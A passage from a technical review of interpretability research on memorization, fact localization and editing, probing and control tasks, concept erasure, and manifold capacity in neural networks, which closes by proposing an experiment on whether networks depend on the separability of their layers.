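They also found that the mislabeled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the other images together, and that the two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions. No layer stood out. These results concern a later period, when the network is memorizing the false labels, so they don't contradict the finding that false labels contribute little at first.

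### How far the two studies conflict

The capacity measurements show where mislabeled images move from one group to another, and the retraining experiment shows whether the network can do without one layer's learned weights. Both findings could hold for the same network. Suppose three late layers each move a cat image mislabeled as a dog part of the way toward the dog images. Resetting one layer leaves the other two in place. If the cat image is already among the dog images when it reaches the last layer, that layer will classify it as a dog even if retrained only on correctly labeled images. Testing whether the late layers hold the false labels jointly would require resetting all of them and retraining them together on correctly labeled images.

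The rewinding results are harder to reconcile. Rewinding the last convolutional layer made a large difference in one study, while rewinding the final layers made little difference in the other. The first study measured accuracy on new images, using 100 categories with up to half of the labels random. The second measured accuracy on memorized images, using ten categories with 10 percent of the labels wrong. Shi and colleagues found that training settings alone can shift separation toward earlier or later layers, and the same may be true of memorization.

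*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) finds no consensus on which parts of a network memorize, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that this varies with the task and architecture.

### Memorization in a few neurons

Maini and colleagues propose that memorization is confined to a small number of neurons spread through the network. They tested 1,000 correctly labeled and 1,000 mislabeled images. For each image, they repeatedly switched off the neuron (or, in convolutional layers, the whole channel) that mattered most for its label, until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. Removing the neurons for a mislabeled image also lowered accuracy on other images less. The critical neurons were scattered over several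 layers, in a similar pattern for both kinds of image.

The lower number suggests that exceptions depend on fewer units than categories do, but it does not prove that five neurons contain the false label. A mislabeled cat resembles many correctly labeled cats, so even a small disturbance might change the answer back to "cat", wherever the label is stored. In image networks, a random sample of several hundred units was enough to measure the geometry of category manifolds, which suggests that category information is spread over many units.

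Training can also steer memorization to chosen neurons. Maini and colleagues trained a network in which some neurons were always active and others were active only for particular training images. When they switched off the image-specific neurons after training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the false labels fell from 99 to 3 percent, while accuracy on new images rose from 79 to 83 percent. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell by 9 points, mostly because of ambiguous or unusual pictures. The method forces a separation between general and specific neurons, so it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

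### Words, names and memorized text in language models

Studies of language models also disagree about which layers are responsible for repeating training text verbatim. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), some researchers trace this to the lower layers, while others reduced it by switching off attention in the highest ones. The paper attributes the conflict to different forms of memorization. A model may recall a passage or guess the rest of it from a few remembered words.

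The early layers seem to matter most for the names of well-known people and places. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) looked for single neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one name across many prompts. For 99 percent of the 200 names tested in Qwen2.5-7B, the best neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name.

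Yona and colleagues then multiplied that neuron's activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 names. Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's signal and also adds the opposite one. But when they activated a name's neuron in a prompt that did not contain the name, the correct answer was among the model's top five guesses 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they activated another name's neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to the model's information about a person, which may be stored in other layers.

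### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If researchers knew which weights hold a fact, they might expect those weights to be the best place to change it. To locate facts, they commonly use causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations.
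2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle". In one model, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92 to 0.1 percent.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activations of a few neighboring layers at one token, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

On average, restoring the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, had the largest effect in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The editing method ROME therefore changes the MLP weights of one of these layers.

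In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They edited each fact at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8 percent. At the layer where ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

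The 94.7 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation probably comes from failed edits at the last layer tested. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every other layer. But the main conclusion does not depend on this figure. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly what tracing itself does.

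Tracing follows information about the current prompt through the activations, while editing changes associations in the weights, so "stored" means something different in each case. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

Later studies mostly support them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and found that one fixed layer per model and dataset usually worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. The gap was largest for a set of biographies. In GPT-2 XL, edits to the biographies succeeded 83 percent of the time at the fixed layer, 89 percent at each fact's best layer and 69 percent at a layer chosen by causal tracing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language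 Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the layers that tracing identified but did not match them exactly.

Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose layers for editing, the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model learned to follow instructions.

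*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for tracing. In a model that processes both images and text, edits at traced layers succeeded slightly more often than edits to the last three layers (95.2 compared with 94.8 percent). But the last layers are a weak alternative, so this doesn't show that tracing finds the best layers to edit.

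The best layers also depend on what a model has to learn. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) froze the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and trained small matrices added to eight early, eight middle or eight late layers, or to all 32. Training the early layers taught the model new words for existing concepts almost as well as training all layers (97 percent accuracy versus nearly 100), but the model then applied those words in unfamiliar contexts only about half as well. New facts were easier to learn in the late layers (52 percent) than in the early ones (32 percent), although ROME edits facts successfully much earlier in a network. Similar differences appeared in most of the other four models. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that a good place to train is not evidence of a separate module for words or facts.

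A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited part held the information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used linear probes to find the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that best distinguished truthful from false answers. A standard edit, which shifts a head's output toward its average for truthful answers, worked better in these heads than in random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the effect of fine-tuning across all layers. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the effect of fine-tuning, though none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy.

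## Does the network use the categories that can be separated?

A category can be perfectly separable in a layer without affecting the network's output, because researchers add the linear readout from outside the network. Suppose one unit is always 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, but every weight from that unit to the next layer is zero. A linear readout of this unit would make no errors, but reversing the unit's sign would not change any of the network's outputs.

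Conversely, a network can use a category that a linear probe fails to separate. Suppose two units, x and y, are each 1 or −1, and the category depends on whether their signs match. No linear readout gets all four combinations right, but the next layer can compute ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y), which is 2 if the signs match and 0 if they differ.

To find out which categories a network uses, researchers have to change its representations and measure the effect on its output. They also need to check that a probe's success reflects the representation and not just what the probe learned in its own training.

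### Probes that learn the task themselves

In a text network, a probe can learn which tag usually goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, so "milk" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these random tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

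They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent text network:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear one can also memorize almost any labels. Even the linear probe gets 71 percent of the meaningless tags right.

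Differences in memorization can distort comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on the first, but it was more selective there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognize there, rather than because that layer represents parts of speech better.

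A control task with only two labels would be a random dichotomy of word manifolds. The manifold capacity for words therefore measures how easily a layer supports such arbitrary labels, and a high value does not mean that the layer organizes words by grammar.

Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one tag in a control task, so the best solution is to memorize the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that seemed unselective because it got 74.5 percent of random tags right, although the study's other tests suggested otherwise. The study questions the assumption that success on a random task can come only from the probe. A representation that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs to learn the word's label. Low selectivity therefore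 does not prove that a property is absent. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means only that we cannot tell what the probe relied on.

Control tasks work best when they target a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied representations from a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict which ones would lead to the right answer. Representations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, they shuffled the labels among representations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

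### Erasing a property

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. To test whether BERT uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from its representations and measured how well it still predicted words. Their method of linear concept erasure, called iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
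2. Take the directions of the classifier's weight vectors, one for each label.
3. Remove these directions from every representation. For one direction w of length 1, this means replacing r with r − (w·r)w, after which the classifier can no longer distinguish any inputs along w.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, because the property may also vary along other directions, and repeat the removal.
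5. Stop when a new classifier is no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

Any damage to a representation could make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for visible words in BERT-base's last layer, where the network predicted 94 percent of words correctly before any removal:

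| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
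| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59 percent of the time. Yet erasing this information from BERT does not make its word predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

Parts of speech clearly matter to the network. Erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered completely, so the loss of the tags can explain the drop.

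The conclusion that dependency labels matter is less certain. Erasing them meant removing 738 of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, which destroys nearly all the information whichever directions are removed. At masked positions, accuracy was 4.7 percent both after erasing the labels and after removing random directions.

The other results at masked positions were mostly similar. Erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57 to 33 percent, and erasing phrase boundaries lowered it by only 1 or 2 points. Erasing the tags lowered accuracy most for words from small grammatical classes, from 82 to 17 percent for determiners and from 78 to 4 percent for conjunctions. For nouns, accuracy fell only from 43 to 34 percent. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

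Elazar and colleagues also erased the tags from one earlier layer at a time and ran the rest of the network. At masked positions, this did the most damage, relative to random removal, around layer 3 and in layer 12. But probes could read the tags accurately only toward the last layers, so probe accuracy alone would not have revealed the importance of layer 3. At visible words, the most important layer was 11, where erasure reduced performance by 41 points, although probes were more than 80 percent accurate in every layer.

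Erasure can overstate or understate how much a network uses a property. It may overstate use by removing other properties that correlate with the target, such as a word's position in the sentence. It can understate use by missing information that is not linear. In the example of two units with matching signs, both categories have the same mean, so linear erasure has no direction to remove. BERT's representations seem to contain such nonlinear information. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags at visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so later layers must have rebuilt the tags from what was left.

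A successful erasure also does not show how many dimensions a network uses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, notes that removing one direction can succeed whether the underlying mechanism has one dimension or eight. The study estimated the number with distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace whose contents can be swapped between inputs to change the answer in a predicted way. In the five models tested, swapping had the largest effect when the subspace had one to five dimensions.

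### Readouts that are not linear

Manifold capacity assumes a linear readout, which suits the last layer of a classifier, but an early layer feeds many nonlinear layers. If an early layer's capacity is no higher than that of structureless data, the layer may have done nothing useful, or it may have arranged the categories in a way that only later layers can use.

Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024), in *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*, developed a theory of capacity for one kind of nonlinear readout. In their model, K hyperplanes divide the space into 2^K regions, called contexts, and each context has its own linear readout:

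score = w_c · x

Here c is the context that contains the point x. The boundary between the two labels can now consist of several flat pieces. If a manifold extends over several contexts, each part must be on the correct side of the boundary for its context.

By Cover's result, the readout in each context can separate up to 2N single random points. K perpendicular hyperplanes put about P/2^K points in each context, so the capacity P/N is 2 × 2^K. Four hyperplanes create 16 contexts and raise the capacity from 2 to 32. Correlated hyperplanes raise it less because they divide the points unevenly, and the context with the most points limits the capacity. For example, if two hyperplanes have a correlation of 0.5, two of the four contexts each contain a third of the points. The capacity is then 2 ÷ ⅓ = 6, compared with 8 for perpendicular hyperplanes.

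Mignacco and colleagues applied the theory to 50 ImageNet categories in ResNet-50. The ordinary linear capacity stayed fairly flat until the last layers. Two contexts were enough to reveal changes in the early layers, and more contexts made them clearer. In the network trained with labels, capacity dipped from the input to the first hidden layer and then rose steadily. In a version trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels, it rose in the early layers but fell toward the end. To reach a capacity of 0.1, the network trained with labels needed 16 contexts in its first hidden layer and only one at the last.

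Part of this trend may have little to do with categories. If each category had 50 unstructured points spread evenly over 16 contexts, the capacity would be 32/50, or 0.64, far above the 0.1 in the first hidden layer. The capacity there is probably lower because all the images share a large component, which puts most of them in the same few contexts. If later layers spread the images more evenly, capacity would rise even for randomly grouped images. Shuffling the images among the categories, as Cohen and colleagues did for linear capacity, would show how large this effect is.

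A more flexible readout also brings back the problem that control tasks expose, because with enough contexts it can separate any labels. The number of contexts measures how complicated a boundary has to be, but not whether the network's later layers compute that boundary.

### Changing a count inside a language model

Intervening on curved representations gives more direct evidence that a network uses them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

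The representations after an early layer, averaged for each count from 1 to 150, lie on a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count even though the averages do not lie on a straight line, so the probe's success is little evidence of the representation's shape.

Gurnee and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model uses the curve. When they removed the curve's main directions, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They then took a line with 42 characters and, at the last two tokens in three early layers, replaced the average representation for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

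Gurnee and colleagues also traced how later parts of the model use the count. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match best when the count is slightly below the width. This match signals that the line is about to end. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, the boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without it 91 percent of the time. They also tested the number of remaining characters by intervention, but not this boundary.

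Measuring probe accuracy or capacity at each layer could not have shown that changing the count changes the output, or which attention heads use the count. But character count is continuous. A count of 42 is close to 43 and far from 120, while categories such as dogs and cats have no such order. Random dichotomies would put 42 and 43 on opposite sides half the time, so a representation well suited to counting could have a low manifold capacity. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory to this case by calculating capacity for readouts that predict continuous values instead of labels. The results on character count therefore show that a network can use the geometry of its representations, but not that it uses the geometry of category manifolds.

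### Moving between ordered categories

Days of the week are closer to ordinary categories, although they still have an order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the representations of all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

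They then replaced the model's representation with points along either a curve or a straight line between the same two answers. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that changing a model's representations along a straight line moved its predictions away from the intended distribution, while changes along a fitted curve kept them closer to it.

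These experiments show that the arrangement of the answers affects the output. Wurgaft and colleagues mainly used layer 28 of 32, which is close to the output, so this effect is less surprising than it would be in an early layer. They also replaced each category with its average, so the experiments do not test whether the radius or dimension of a category's manifold matters.

Arithmetic provides a stricter test. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined 108 properties of addition and multiplication problems, such as carries and digits, in three language models. For each combination of model, layer and property, they tested four claims:

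- The property is decodable from the representations.
- The representations form a specific shape, such as a helix.
- The shape belongs to the property itself and is not inherited from a related one.
- Changing the representation along the shape's directions affects the answer.

Without preprocessing, 89 percent of the combinations passed the first test. The researchers could test whether the shape was inherited in 1,330 combinations. It was inherited in 81 percent of these, and only 46 of the 1,330 passed all four tests. In 23 × 17 = 391, for instance, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so the representation of the last digit may just reflect that of the partial product.

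Few combinations passed, but this does not mean that the models rarely use what probes find, because each combination had to meet several strict thresholds and inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others did. The results do show that a model can rely on a related property even when a probe finds the tested one and changing the representation affects the answer. The same could be true of object categories, where a network might rely on a texture or background that correlates with the category.

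### The missing experiment on capacity

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a layer's manifold capacity and then altered the layer's representations to test whether the network depends on that capacity. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) intervenes in four language models, but it uses "capacity" to mean how strongly changes to a representation affect the output.

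The closest study is *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which changed what the model wrote but did not alter its activations. In work on generalization, Chou and colleagues used capacity-based measures to compare trained networks but did not change the networks' representations.

The logic-tree task would suit the missing experiment well. Just before the model combines two earlier results, researchers could shrink the difference between "true" and "false" for one of them to a tenth of its size. A probe might still read the result perfectly, but capacity would fall. Researchers would have to make this change in every layer where the result is separable, and compare it with an equally large change in a random direction. If the model made many more mistakes when the difference shrank but not after the random change, it would need the result to be strongly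 separable, not merely present. If its answers stayed the same, high capacity would be a by-product of the computation.
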